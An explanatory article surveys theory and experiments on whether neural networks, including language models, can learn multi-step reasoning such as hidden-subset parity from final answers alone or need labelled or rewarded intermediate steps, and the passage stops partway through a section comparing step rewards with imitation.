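# Learning multi-step reasoning from intermediate steps or from final answers only

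## Final answers, worked steps and step rewards

People can solve many problems in arithmetic, logic and programming only by working out intermediate results. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce text one small piece at a time, and they tend to do better on such problems when they write out intermediate results, called a chain of thought, before the answer. To teach a model to reason this way, developers can train it on worked solutions or on marks for each step of its own attempts. Both are expensive, because someone who understands the problem has to write or read every line. Correct final answers are much cheaper, and for many mathematics problems a program can check them without human help. So it matters a good deal whether a model must see the steps to learn or can learn from final answers alone.

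Theorems that appear to give opposite answers to this question mostly don't contradict each other, because they concern different kinds of training information with overlapping names. A small concrete problem helps to tell these kinds apart.

### The parity problem

The parity of a group of bits is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. In the learning problem, the input is a string of random bits, but only the bits in a fixed subset of positions count, and the learner is not told which ones. It must learn from examples to predict the parity for new strings. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, study the version in which exactly half of the positions count.

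Take 8 bits, and let positions 1, 4, 6 and 7 be the ones that count. For the input 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0, the bits in those positions are 1, 1, 0 and 1. That makes three ones, so the answer is 1, for odd. (The whole string contains four ones, so a learner that counted everything would get this one wrong.) The same answer comes out of a tree of smaller parities:

```
            1              parity of all four: odd
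          /   \
        0       1          parity of each pair
       / \     / \
      1   1   0   1        bits 1, 4, 6 and 7
```

Each sub-result in the tree depends on only two values below it and equals 1 exactly when they differ. The tree has three sub-results, and the top one is the answer.

The running example from here on is a larger version of the same problem, in which the input has 64 bits and the learner must determine whether an unknown subset of 32 contains an odd number of ones. Its tree has 16 parities of pairs, then 8 parities of pairs of pairs, then 4, 2 and 1, for a total of 31 sub-results. Wies and colleagues write the sub-results after the input, lowest level first, so a fully worked example is 64 bits followed by 31 more. There are about 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> ways to choose 32 positions out of 64. A learner that has found 31 of the 32 positions and takes the parity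 of those is right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

### Four kinds of training information

Here is one training record of each kind for the 8-bit input above.

| Kind | Record | Who wrote the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only example | 10110010, answer 1 | nobody |
| Step labels | 10110010, then 0, 1, 1 | a teacher; all are correct |
| Outcome reward | 10110010, attempt 1, 0, 1; score 1 | the learner |
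| Step reward | 10110010, attempt 1, 0, 1; scores 0, 0, 1 | the learner |

The attempt in the last two rows gets both pairs wrong, but the two mistakes cancel and the final answer is right. The outcome reward is therefore the full 1, while the step rewards show where the mistakes are.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the difference between answer-only examples and step labels. An answer-only example pairs an input with the last symbol of a chain of length T, while step labels give the learner all T symbols. In both cases, the learner is tested on predicting the last symbol for a new input. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) compare this to learning mathematics from a master, either from the finished proofs alone or by also watching the false starts and abandoned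 approaches. The comparison slightly overstates what step labels provide, since the chain in the formal model contains only the steps of the correct procedure. In the parity problem, step labels give the value of each sub-result but not the input positions it came from.

The standard data formats for rewards come from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. With step rewards, a record lists each situation the learner was in, what it did there, and a score for that action. With an outcome reward, the record lists the same situations and actions but gives only one total score at the end. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, describes the difficulty as "not hidden states but missing correctness labels". The learner can see every step of the attempt but isn't told whether each one is correct.

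Much of the apparent conflict between results starts with the difference between outcome rewards and answer-only examples. An outcome reward comes with a complete written attempt, whereas an answer-only example contains no steps. A proof that training on answer-only examples fails for some problem therefore does not automatically apply to outcome rewards, and proving that outcome rewards suffice does not show that answer-only examples would.

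When a model writes its own attempts and a program checks them against a known answer, the attempts add no new facts about the problem, because anyone with the answer-only example could have produced both the attempts and their scores. But each score now applies to a written chain, so training can make the steps of a successful chain more probable. Attempts can add information when something more competent than the learner produced them. The setting of Jia and colleagues allows for this because a separate policy collects the data.

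Step rewards need someone or something to judge each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), human labellers marked each step of model-written solutions to competition-style mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for ambiguous steps, such as those that were valid but unhelpful. The training set has about 800,000 step marks on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), annotators instead marked the first major mistake, and every step from there on counted as incorrect. Under that rule, the attempt in the table would score 0, 0, 0, because the last step, although correct, comes after a mistake.

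Definitions also differ on how the single score relates to the step scores. For Jia and colleagues the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. Emadi takes it to be their product, so that one bad step spoils the whole, and gives the arithmetic: a chain of 100 steps, each right 99% of the time, has on average 99 correct steps but is correct throughout only about 37% of the time. (The parity attempt above breaks the product rule: two of its step scores are 0, yet its outcome score is 1, because the mistakes cancel.)

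Most papers use only two terms, "process supervision" and "outcome supervision", for these four things. Uesato and colleagues use "process-based" both for imitating human-written solutions and for human marks on the model's own steps. They use "outcome-based" both for training the model to produce the bare answer and for rewarding it when the answer is right. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, call training on the correct steps a form of process supervision. Lightman and colleagues use the terms for the information used to train a reward model, a second model that scores solutions; they deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that writes the solutions. A claim that process supervision beats outcome supervision can therefore refer to any of several comparisons.

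### How a model learns from them

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable parameters. To train it by gradient descent, one first chooses a loss, a number that is large when the network's predictions are bad. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose. Each update moves all the parameters a little in the opposite direction:

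W<sub>new</sub> = W<sub>old</sub> − η ∇ℓ(W<sub>old</sub>),

where W stands for the parameters, ℓ for the loss and η for the step size, or learning rate. In full gradient descent the loss is an average over all the data. Stochastic gradient descent uses one randomly chosen example, or a few, at each update.

Language models generate text autoregressively. The model produces the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, appends it, and repeats. Joshi and colleagues model this as applying the same function f, from strings to single symbols, T times, with the last symbol as the answer. In the 64-bit problem, T is 31 if the model writes out the whole tree.

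Training with step labels usually relies on teacher forcing. Suppose the model predicts 1 for the first pair in the 8-bit example, where the correct value is 0. The loss penalizes the error, but the model receives the correct 0 instead of its own 1 as input when it predicts the next sub-result. At test time the model gets no such corrections, so a wrong early result becomes input to the steps that depend on it. Kim and Suzuki note the known drawback that a model trained this way may handle its own errors poorly.

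Reinforcement learning trains a system on scores for what it does, called rewards, without giving it correct outputs to imitate. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) applies these terms to language models in the usual way. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. The reward is zero at every step until the end, when a checker awards 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. The full sequence of states and actions in one attempt is a trajectory, and the number of steps in it is the horizon, H. Researchers can choose what counts as a step. Uesato and colleagues treat each line of a solution as one action, so a ten-line solution has a horizon of 10, whereas counting each token as an action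 might give a horizon of a few hundred.

Gradient methods also work here. In a policy-gradient method, each update changes the parameters to raise the expected reward, which makes the actions in well-rewarded attempts more likely.

### Enough data, or enough computing time

A learner can fail because it has too few examples, or because it cannot work out what the examples imply. Sample complexity, which measures only the first problem, is the number of examples that suffices to bring the error below a chosen level with a chosen confidence, however long the computation takes. A problem is computationally hard when the data suffice but no known or permitted algorithm finds the answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

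Data can fully determine an answer that is still hard to compute, as factoring shows. Someone who learns that 8,633 is the product of two primes can find them, 89 and 97, with a few minutes of trial division. A 600-digit product of two primes also determines both of them, but no known method for ordinary computers factors such products in polynomial time.

The correct subset in a parity problem can be identified from very little data. Any wrong subset gives the same answer as the right one on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example rules out about half of the wrong subsets that remain. After 80 examples, the chance that even one of the 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> wrong candidates still fits is below one in 600,000. Kim and Suzuki point out that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, can find the subset efficiently from a number of examples proportional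 to the number of bits. But Gaussian elimination works by combining examples with one another, and in the setting they analyse the learner receives only an averaged gradient, so it can't combine examples freely. Whether parity is hard therefore depends on which algorithms are allowed.

### Three positions

Three theoretical results address whether a learner must see the intermediate steps. Wies and colleagues prove that on some problems, such as parity, gradient training on answer-only examples cannot succeed in a feasible number of updates, while step labels make the same problems learnable. Jia and colleagues prove that outcome rewards need at most polynomially more data than step rewards as the number of steps grows, provided that the data cover the relevant states and actions well enough. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*,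 prove for a simple model and task that outcome rewards alone can lead the model to write out the steps, if it has some initial competence and the training data include enough easy cases.

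## Why training on final answers fails on parity problems

The negative half of Wies and colleagues' result relies on a theorem from *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) proved that in a parity problem, the gradient of the loss is almost the same whichever subset of bits determines the answer. A learner that follows the gradient therefore gets almost no information about which subset is correct.

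### The gradient is nearly the same for every subset

The algebra is easier with +1 and −1 in place of the bits 0 and 1. The parity of a group is the product of its values, which is −1 for an odd number of 1 bits and +1 for an even number. Here h<sub>S</sub>(x) denotes the product of the values of x at the positions in S.

Now take two different subsets and multiply their parities. A position that lies in both subsets contributes its value twice, and since (−1)² = 1 it drops out. With {1, 4, 6, 7} and {1, 4, 6, 8}, for example, only x<sub>7</sub>x<sub>8</sub> is left. For uniformly random inputs that product is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so its average, written E, is zero:

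E[h<sub>S</sub>(x) h<sub>S′</sub>(x)] = 0 whenever S ≠ S′.

So any two different parities are uncorrelated, however much their subsets overlap.

Next, let p<sub>w</sub>(x) be the output of a network with parameters w, and let the loss F<sub>h</sub>(w) be the average of ½(p<sub>w</sub>(x) − h(x))², where h is the target. Its gradient is

∇F<sub>h</sub>(w) = E[p<sub>w</sub>(x) g(x)] − E[h(x) g(x)],

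where g(x) lists the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each parameter. The first term does not contain h, so it is common to all targets. Everything the gradient reveals about the target is in the second term, which has one entry per parameter. Entry j is the correlation between the target and a function g<sub>j</sub> that doesn't depend on the target.

A single function can't correlate strongly with many functions that are uncorrelated with one another. To see why, think of functions as vectors, with E[ab] as the dot product of a and b. The parities are then perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the correlations are the coordinates of g<sub>j</sub> along them. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of those coordinates cannot add up to more than the squared length of g<sub>j</sub>:

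Σ<sub>h</sub> E[h(x) g<sub>j</sub>(x)]² ≤ E[g<sub>j</sub>(x)²].

Dividing by the number of possible targets, N, turns the sum into an average over targets. Adding up over all parameters then gives the theorem:

average over h of ‖∇F<sub>h</sub>(w) − common term‖² ≤ G² / N,

where G² is the average squared length of g(x). The design of the network enters only through G, so a deeper or wider network doesn't escape the bound. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the same bound for a broad class of classification losses.

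In the 64-bit problem, N is about 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so the gradient typically differs from the common term by at most G divided by 1.35 billion. Single-precision numbers have about seven significant digits, too few to register a difference of that relative size, though double precision, with about sixteen, would register it. Sampling also obscures the difference, because an average over n random examples has an error of roughly G/√n, which shrinks to the size of the difference only at around 10<sup>18</sup> examples.

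### From one gradient to a whole training run

A learner might combine weak signals from many training steps. Michael Kearns's statistical query model, from 1998, makes it possible to bound what a whole training run can achieve. In this model, the learner chooses a function of one input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the data distribution rather than any individual examples. This average may be off by up to a tolerance τ.

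Each entry of a gradient is an average of this kind, up to scaling, and limited precision acts as the tolerance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a proof by Feldman, Guzmán and Vempala that a statistical query algorithm can carry out gradient methods with approximate gradients. The statistical query model excludes methods that combine individual examples, such as Gaussian elimination.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains intuitively why parities are hard in this model. By the Pythagorean argument above, one query can correlate by more than τ with at most 1/τ² candidates. The reply may be zero for all the others, so each query may rule out only 1/τ² candidates, and the learner needs roughly Nτ² queries to search all N. Lev Reyzin's survey, *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), gives the rigorous lower bound as (Nτ² − 1)/2 when the N functions are nearly uncorrelated.

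The same counting works for whole gradients. Suppose each gradient in the 64-bit problem has an error of up to G/10,000. For any parameter values, at most 10<sup>8</sup> of the subsets have a gradient that differs from the common term by more than G/10,000. For all other subsets, the error can make the gradient exactly equal to the common term, and the learner then takes the same step whatever the target is. Each update therefore rules out at most 10<sup>8</sup> subsets, and ruling out half of all the subsets takes about nine billion updates.

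With an error of only G/1,000,000, however, the same calculation gives about 900,000 updates, which is feasible. So at 64 bits the strength of the result depends heavily on the assumed precision. But the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of bits, which soon outweighs the gain from higher precision. With 128 bits, 64 of which count toward the parity, there are 2.4 × 10<sup>37</sup> subsets, and even the more precise learner needs about 10<sup>25</sup> updates.

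From this, Wies and colleagues conclude that, for most target parities, the error rate stays close to one half unless the number of gradient updates is exponential in the number of bits. The weak point is the assumption that error in the gradient can turn it into the common term. Real rounding errors aren't chosen to hinder learning, and Kim and Suzuki note that the theorem holds only for certain adversarial errors, chosen to do the most harm.

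### What happens in experiments

Networks fail at sizes well below 64 bits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer, wide enough to represent any parity of its inputs, to compute the parity of randomly chosen subsets. At around 30 bits, it did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. Wies and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 32-bit examples that gave only the final answer. It was the size of BERT-base, a widely used model from 2018, and it learned nothing in more than two million steps.

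Rounding is an unlikely explanation for 30-bit inputs. Thirty bits have about 10<sup>9</sup> subsets, so gradients can differ by up to about G/33,000, which single precision can represent. Sampling noise is a more likely explanation, because an average over a batch of 100 examples has an error of about G/10.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested a task with two parts that are each easy. Each input is a set of k small black-and-white images, each containing one straight line that slopes up or down. The answer is the product of the k slopes, coded as +1 and −1. One network scores each image and a second combines the scores. The researchers trained this pair in two ways, on the final answer alone and with an additional loss for the slope of each image.

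With the additional loss, the networks quickly reached a good solution for every number of images k in the experiment. When trained on final answers alone, they succeeded for one or two images but failed completely for three, even though they ran for 20,000 iterations instead of 2,500. The final answer reveals an image's slope only to someone who knows all the other slopes, so the learner lacks information about how to read a single image. It doesn't also have to find a hidden subset, since every image counts. For a simplified version with Gaussian inputs, the researchers prove that the gradient's information about the image classifier shrinks exponentially with k. In the actual experiment, they found that the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradients at the start of training was extremely small for three or more images.

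Gülçehre and Bengio had reported a similar failure in *Knowledge Matters* (2016), on a task that combined image recognition with a simple logical formula. They blamed local minima, which are parameter settings that no small change improves but that are far from the best. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead attribute the failure to uninformative and noisy gradients. The difference matters because a method for escaping local minima doesn't help if the gradient carries no information about how to change the parameters.

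### Kim and Suzuki's bound for finite data

The derivation above averages over all possible inputs, but real training uses a finite set of examples. With n examples, two different parities typically have a correlation of about 1/√n by chance. The Pythagorean argument requires them to be exactly uncorrelated, so it no longer applies directly.

Kim and Suzuki prove a version that allows for this. The inputs are uniformly random, and the target is the parity of a random subset of k out of d bits, where k is a fixed fraction of d. The model can be any differentiable model that processes each example separately. The learner may use any iterative procedure, but it receives only approximate gradients of the squared loss over the n examples. A model that always outputs 0 has a squared error of 1, which is the natural baseline.

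If n is exponential in d, there is an exponentially small gradient error that keeps the learner exponentially close to the baseline after any polynomial number of queries. For polynomial amounts of data the guarantee is weaker. Let the model's gradients have size at most d<sup>a</sup>, the gradient error be about d<sup>−b</sup>, and the learner make at most d<sup>c</sup> queries. Then its squared error is at least 1 − O(d<sup>−e</sup>), provided that the number of examples is at least of order

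d<sup>4a + 4b + 2c + 2e + 1</sup>.

The proof constructs the error by replacing the true gradient with the average gradient over all target subsets whenever the two are close enough. For most target subsets this happens at every step, so the trained model is the same whichever of them is correct.

The theorem needs a large sample to prove that learning fails, because chance correlations in a small sample make the gradients differ more from target to target, and the proof can't rule out that a learner might exploit those differences. For 64 bits and 100,000 examples, the bound on the variation is about a tenth of the largest squared gradient, which is too weak to rule out learning. Kim and Suzuki need more than d<sup>11</sup> examples to contrast answer-only training with their positive result, in which step labels make one gradient update enough. For d = 64 that is 7.4 × 10<sup>19</sup>,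 ignoring constants, or four times the number of different 64-bit strings. The theorem therefore describes what happens as d grows, and doesn't show that learning fails at the size of the running example.

Kim and Suzuki trained a small transformer on 100,000 examples of 64 bits, 32 of which determine the answer. The answer-only version could generate a full chain of 31 intermediate values, but the loss applied only to the last one. It stopped improving almost immediately, with outputs near zero for every input, and using more layers didn't help. The plotted run lasted only 350 updates, each on the full dataset, so it is weaker evidence of permanent failure than the two million steps Wies and colleagues ran on the smaller problem.

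### Small subsets and full parities

The number of possible subsets depends strongly on how many bits count toward the parity. The table lists this number for 64-bit inputs, along with the resulting limit on how much the gradient typically differs from the common term.

| Bits that count | Possible subsets | Limit on the typical difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,016 | G/45 |
| 3 | 41,664 | G/204 |
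| 4 | 635,376 | G/797 |
| 8 | 4.4 × 10<sup>9</sup> | G/66,500 |
| 32 | 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> | G/1.35 billion |
| 64 | 1 | G |

When only a few bits count, the gradient can carry a usable signal. Barak and colleagues found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that ordinary networks learn such sparse parities from answers alone, in a number of steps that grows roughly as d<sup>k</sup>, where d is the number of input bits and k is the number that count. For three bits out of 64, d<sup>k</sup> is about 260,000. For a fixed small k, this growth is polynomial in d, but each additional bit that counts raises the exponent.

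They also describe a three-layer network that can represent the parity of four bits by taking the parity of each pair and then the parity of the two results, much like the tree in the 8-bit example. Training it one layer at a time gives the first layer a gradient of exactly zero, but training all the layers together on the final answer worked in small experiments. So a network can sometimes learn a composed problem without step labels.

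The counting argument doesn't explain the last row of the table. When all 64 bits count, there is only one possible target, so the argument doesn't apply, yet standard networks also fail on the full parity in practice. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves a hardness result for any single fixed subset, including the full one. A program that simply outputs the right function trivially "learns" a fixed target, so the proof has to specify the network and the training method.

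Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of the inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. The weights start as Gaussian random numbers, and every update follows the exact gradient plus fresh Gaussian noise. The loss is the negative of the correlation between output and parity, so a perfect network scores −1 and a useless one scores 0. A network with k + 1 units can reach −1. But if k is large enough compared with the logarithms of the network's size, the noise level and the number of updates T, the score after T updates lies within e<sup>−k/18</sup> of zero. The probability that this fails is at most

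(η√T / 2σ + T + 2) e<sup>−k/18</sup>,

where η is the step size and σ the noise level.

The proof depends on how well a parity correlates with a yes-or-no rule of the form "is this weighted sum positive?", because that correlation determines the gradient of each unit. For Gaussian random weights, the average squared correlation is below 6e<sup>−k/4</sup>. Some weights give a much higher correlation, such as equal weights on exactly the right positions. But typical gradients are so small that noise dominates and the weights follow a random walk, which is very unlikely to reach the few good regions.

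For k = 32, the bound guarantees nothing from the fourth update on, because the failure probability it allows exceeds 1. For a full parity with a noise level of 1, the minimum number of units and a million updates, the theorem's conditions hold only at about 2,200 bits or more. In practice, networks fail at around 30 bits, so the theorem offers a plausible mechanism for the failure but doesn't predict the number of bits at which it begins. Shoshani and Shamir prove a similar result for the squared loss, but only for a single unit.

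### Other algorithms and other inputs

Whether the full parity can be learned also depends on the network. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a suitable LSTM, a recurrent network that reads its input one item at a time, can learn it.

Wies and colleagues state in a footnote that their negative result holds for full gradient descent but not for stochastic gradient descent. Abbe and Sandon, in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), prove that stochastic gradient descent with small enough batches can learn parities in polynomial time from a carefully designed starting point that contains no information about the target. A gradient computed from one example, rather than averaged over many, can transmit the example itself, and the specially built network can store examples and run Gaussian elimination on them. Nobody trains networks this way, and Shoshani and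 Shamir conjecture, so far without proof, that parities remain hard for stochastic gradient descent on an extremely broad class of architectures.

Finally, the derivation needs inputs for which the possible targets are uncorrelated. These inputs don't have to be bits. Shamir proved in 2016 that the gradient is similarly uninformative for periodic functions of a weighted sum when the inputs follow a smooth distribution, such as a Gaussian. But a modest change to the inputs can remove the difficulty. Suppose that each bit in the 64-bit problem is a one only 5% of the time, so its average value in the ±1 notation is 0.9. The average product of one bit and the final answer is then 0.9<sup>31</sup>, or about 0.038, if the bit belongs to the subset, and 0.9<sup>33</sup>, or about 0.031, if it doesn't. A million answer-only examples determine each of these averages to within about 0.001, which is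 precise enough to identify all 32 positions without any intermediate steps.

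## How labels for the sub-tasks make the same problems learnable

With answer-only examples, a learner in the 64-bit problem has to pick one subset out of 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Step labels break that choice into 31 small ones. Each label is the parity of two earlier entries, which may be input bits or sub-results. The first label has only the 64 bits before it, so it has 2,016 candidate pairs. The last label, the answer itself, has 94 entries before it (64 bits and 30 sub-results), which makes 94 × 93 / 2 = 4,371 pairs. A learner that tried every pair for all 31 labels would need 96,751 tests.

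These tests need little data. After 40 worked examples, the chance that even one wrong pair still fits is below one in ten million.

Gradient descent also benefits from this reduction, even though it doesn't test pairs one by one. The limit on how much the gradient typically differs between targets rises from G/1.35 billion for the final answer alone to G/45 for the first label. The higher limit removes an obstacle but doesn't prove that gradient descent succeeds with sub-task labels. Wies and colleagues gave the first such proof for neural networks.

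### A recurrent network that learns the steps

Their proof concerns an Elman network, a simple recurrent network that dates from 1990. It reads a sequence one entry at a time and keeps a list of m numbers, the hidden state h, which it updates at every entry:

h<sub>t</sub> = ReLU(W h<sub>t−1</sub> + A e<sub>t</sub>), f<sub>t</sub> = B · h<sub>t</sub>.

Here e<sub>t</sub> encodes the entry at position t, and the sign of the output f<sub>t</sub> is the network's prediction of the next entry. Training changes only W and leaves the matrix A, the vector B and the starting state at their random values.

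Starting from the last input bit of a worked example, the network predicts each next entry. The loss is the average of log(1 + e<sup>−y f</sup>) over these predictions, where f is the network's output and y is the correct value, coded as +1 or −1. The 64-bit problem has 31 such predictions, and the final answer has the same weight as the others. The loss excludes predictions of the input bits, which are random.

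Training uses teacher forcing, and a lemma connects it with the situation at test time, when the network must rely on its own sub-results:

P(final answer wrong at test time) ≤ sum over all steps of P(step wrong under teacher forcing).

Until the network makes its first mistake, the chain it has written matches the correct one, so it would have made the same mistake under teacher forcing. The chance of any mistake is therefore at most the sum of the steps' error rates under teacher forcing. If each of the 31 steps is wrong 0.1% of the time, the answer is wrong at most 3.1% of the time. The lemma counts every chain with a mistake as a failure, which slightly overstates the error rate for parity, because pairs of mistakes cancel. With independent mistakes at 1% of steps, the limit is 31%, but the true error rate is about 23%.

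The lemma reduces the problem to learning each step from correct inputs. To show that each step can be learned, Wies and colleagues adapt a theorem by Wang and colleagues on recurrent networks, which applies if every label is the sign of a polynomial in a weighted sum of at most N earlier entries. The parity of two bits has this form. Their sum s is 0, 1 or 2, and 2(s − 1)² − 1 is then +1, −1 or +1, which is the parity in ±1 notation. So N and the degree are both 2. Without the sub-results in the sequence, the answer depends on 32 input bits, so N is 32, and the guarantee becomes useless because the resources it requires grow exponentially with N.

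The theorem guarantees an error below ε, averaged over the training run, with probability 1 − δ, after a number of updates of order

((φ + log(1/δ)) / ε)²,

provided that the hidden state is large enough (polynomial in the number of updates, the sequence length and 1/δ). The complexity term φ grows as L<sup>16 + 3N + degree</sup>, where L is the length of the input sequence including sub-results. For parity the exponent is 24, according to the definition in the appendix, although the main text gives φ as merely proportional to the number of bits.

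Squaring gives L<sup>48</sup>. For the running example L is 94, so the bound is about 5 × 10<sup>94</sup> updates, even without the constants and the factor 1/ε². Trying all 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> subsets would be far quicker. L<sup>48</sup> falls below the number of subsets only at around 460 bits. The theorem establishes that growth is polynomial with labels and exponential without them, but its numbers don't predict real training times.

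Training is much faster in practice. Wies and colleagues trained their transformers on inputs of 8 to 256 bits, with and without the labels, normally for 100,000 steps. Without labels, they had to extend training to 300,000 steps for 16 bits and two million for 18 bits. The 32-bit problem, which the answer-only model never learned, was easy with labels. Accuracy typically stayed at chance for a while, then rose above 95% soon after passing 60%.

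The appendix also extends the positive theorem to full gradient descent with arbitrary errors in the gradient, as long as they are polynomially small. Learning with labels therefore works even when these errors are chosen to do the most harm, whereas exponentially small errors are enough to prevent learning without labels.

### Any efficient computation, and very simple models

The argument applies to much more than parity. Any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time also has a circuit with polynomially many logic gates, each with only a few inputs. If the training sequence lists the output of every gate, with each gate after its inputs, then every label again depends on only a few earlier entries, and a polynomial of bounded degree can reproduce it. The same network can therefore learn any function in this class when it is trained on these intermediate labels.

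Pseudorandom functions give a stronger contrast than parity. Gaussian elimination can solve parity from answers alone, so parity is hard only for restricted learners. A pseudorandom function is quick to evaluate with a secret key, but under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish it from a random function by its inputs and outputs, so no efficient learner of any kind can predict it noticeably better than chance from answer-only examples. Gradient descent can learn it when the training data include the gate outputs, which reveal the key.

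Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proves a similar result for much simpler models. His main example uses a separate linear rule for each position in the chain, which takes a weighted sum of all earlier entries and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. Standard algorithms learn such rules efficiently. If one rule takes m(ε, δ) examples to learn with error ε and failure probability δ, then a chain of T rules takes m(ε/T, δ/T), since each step must be T times more reliable to keep the total error at ε. (Later theorems reduce this dependence on chain length to a logarithm or remove it, as *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) recounts.)

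A single linear rule can't compute even the parity of two bits, but two in sequence can. For bits a and b, let the first step c be 1 if a + b ≥ 2, and let the second be 1 if a + b − 2c ≥ 1. In the same way, a linear predictor can carry out any circuit of T threshold gates in T steps, which is enough for every efficiently computable function. Which steps count as simple depends on the learner. The pairwise tree from the running example would be the wrong set of labels for a linear predictor, because each of its steps is too hard for one linear rule.

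Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a model needs its length complexity. For the parity of n bits, linear rules need a number of steps proportional to log n, while the tree needs a number proportional to n. Linear rules can do this by counting the ones in binary. Let s be the number of ones among the 32 relevant bits. The first step checks whether s is at least 32, the next whether the remainder is at least 16, and so on for 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each step gives one binary digit of s, and the sixth and last digit is the parity.

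These six labels also make the relevant bits easy to find. The second label is nearly a majority vote of those bits. Its correlation is about 0.14 with each relevant bit and zero with every other bit, so a few thousand examples are enough to identify the whole subset. Wies and colleagues left open whether a constant number of labels could give the same exponential advantage. This one label would be enough to identify the subset, but a network would still have to learn to compute the parity, which is hard for standard networks even when the subset is fixed.

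Using fewer steps can also make the steps harder to learn. If each step may take the parity of up to four entries, the 64-bit problem needs only 8 + 2 + 1 = 11 labels, but the last one has more than a million candidate groups instead of 4,371. Malach proves that, in general, using parities of up to k entries shortens the chain by a factor of about k, while the difficulty of learning each step by gradient methods grows exponentially with k.

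Malach tested how far detailed steps can make up for a simple model by training a network with 775 million parameters to multiply two four-digit numbers. The network had no attention, the mechanism transformers use to select earlier tokens, but its training text showed the whole multiplication procedure. It got 96.9% of held-out products exactly right, the same as a fine-tuned transformer with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 got 5.3% at the time, but it had no comparable training on this task. Malach's network also used a custom encoding that turned each product of two digits into a single lookup, and it trained on three quarters of all possible pairs.

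### A transformer that learns parity in one update

Kim and Suzuki obtain far better numbers than Wies and colleagues by analysing a small transformer designed for parity. At each position in the chain, its attention layer takes a weighted average of the earlier entries. A fixed function then maps an average of 0 to −1 and an average of 1 or −1 to +1. In ±1 notation, two entries average to 0 exactly when they differ, so this function computes their parity. Because the function is fixed, the model only has to learn which two entries to average.

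Before training, the attention layer gives all earlier entries equal weight. The gradient for each attention weight contains averages, over the training examples, of products such as x<sub>m</sub>x<sub>a</sub>x<sub>b</sub>, where m is the position of the label and a and b are earlier positions. If the label is the parity of x<sub>a</sub> and x<sub>b</sub>, this product is always 1. Otherwise it is usually equally likely to be +1 or −1, so its average over n examples is only about 1/√n in size. With somewhat more than d² examples for d input bits, the gradient is about 1/d² at the two correct positions and clearly smaller at all others. One update with a step size slightly above d² then moves almost all the attention to those two positions.

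For 64 bits, d² is 4,096. The model learns all 31 steps together in the single update, because teacher forcing gives every step correct inputs from the start.

Without teacher forcing, the labels still appear in the loss, but the model generates its own chain during training. Its sub-results are useless at first, so later steps that depend on them get bad inputs, and the resulting errors can overwhelm the gradient. Kim and Suzuki change the procedure to prevent this. They let each sub-result depend on everything up to the level below it, so the model can write a whole level at a time, in 5 rounds for 32 relevant bits. They also run the model on extra unlabeled random strings. If a level outputs almost nothing but −1 on these strings, it has not learned its task yet, and a filter sets the levels above it to zero. They also round the weights to whole numbers after every update. With these changes,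 the model provably learns one level per update, so 5 updates suffice.

The experiments on the running example use smaller, more realistic step sizes. The model with teacher forcing succeeded within the same 350 updates in which the answer-only version failed. Its error on the sub-results fell gradually to almost zero, and its error on the answer then dropped quickly. The model with the filter also succeeded, in stages, as one level after another became accurate. Labels alone did not guarantee success, even with the parity of pairs built into the model. A model trained with labels but neither teacher forcing nor the filter got many sub-results right and then became unstable, and its final answers were never better than guesses.

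### Rewarding steps and imitating them

A learner can also be taught the correct steps by scoring its own attempts at them. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares step rewards with imitation of step labels (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) for parity, AND and OR over an unknown subset of bits. The paper uses a one-layer transformer similar to Kim and Suzuki's, in which each level of the tree takes input only from the level directly below. This restriction stands in for what a real model would have learned in pretraining.

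In the 8-bit example from the first section, the correct chain is 0, 1, 1. If the learner writes 1, 1, 0, its first step is wrong. Its last step doesn't match the label, but it is the correct parity of the two values the learner wrote before it. The step reward in this analysis scores each step given the learner's previous ones, so the last step gets full reward. Imitation without teacher forcing compares the last step with the fixed label and penalizes it.

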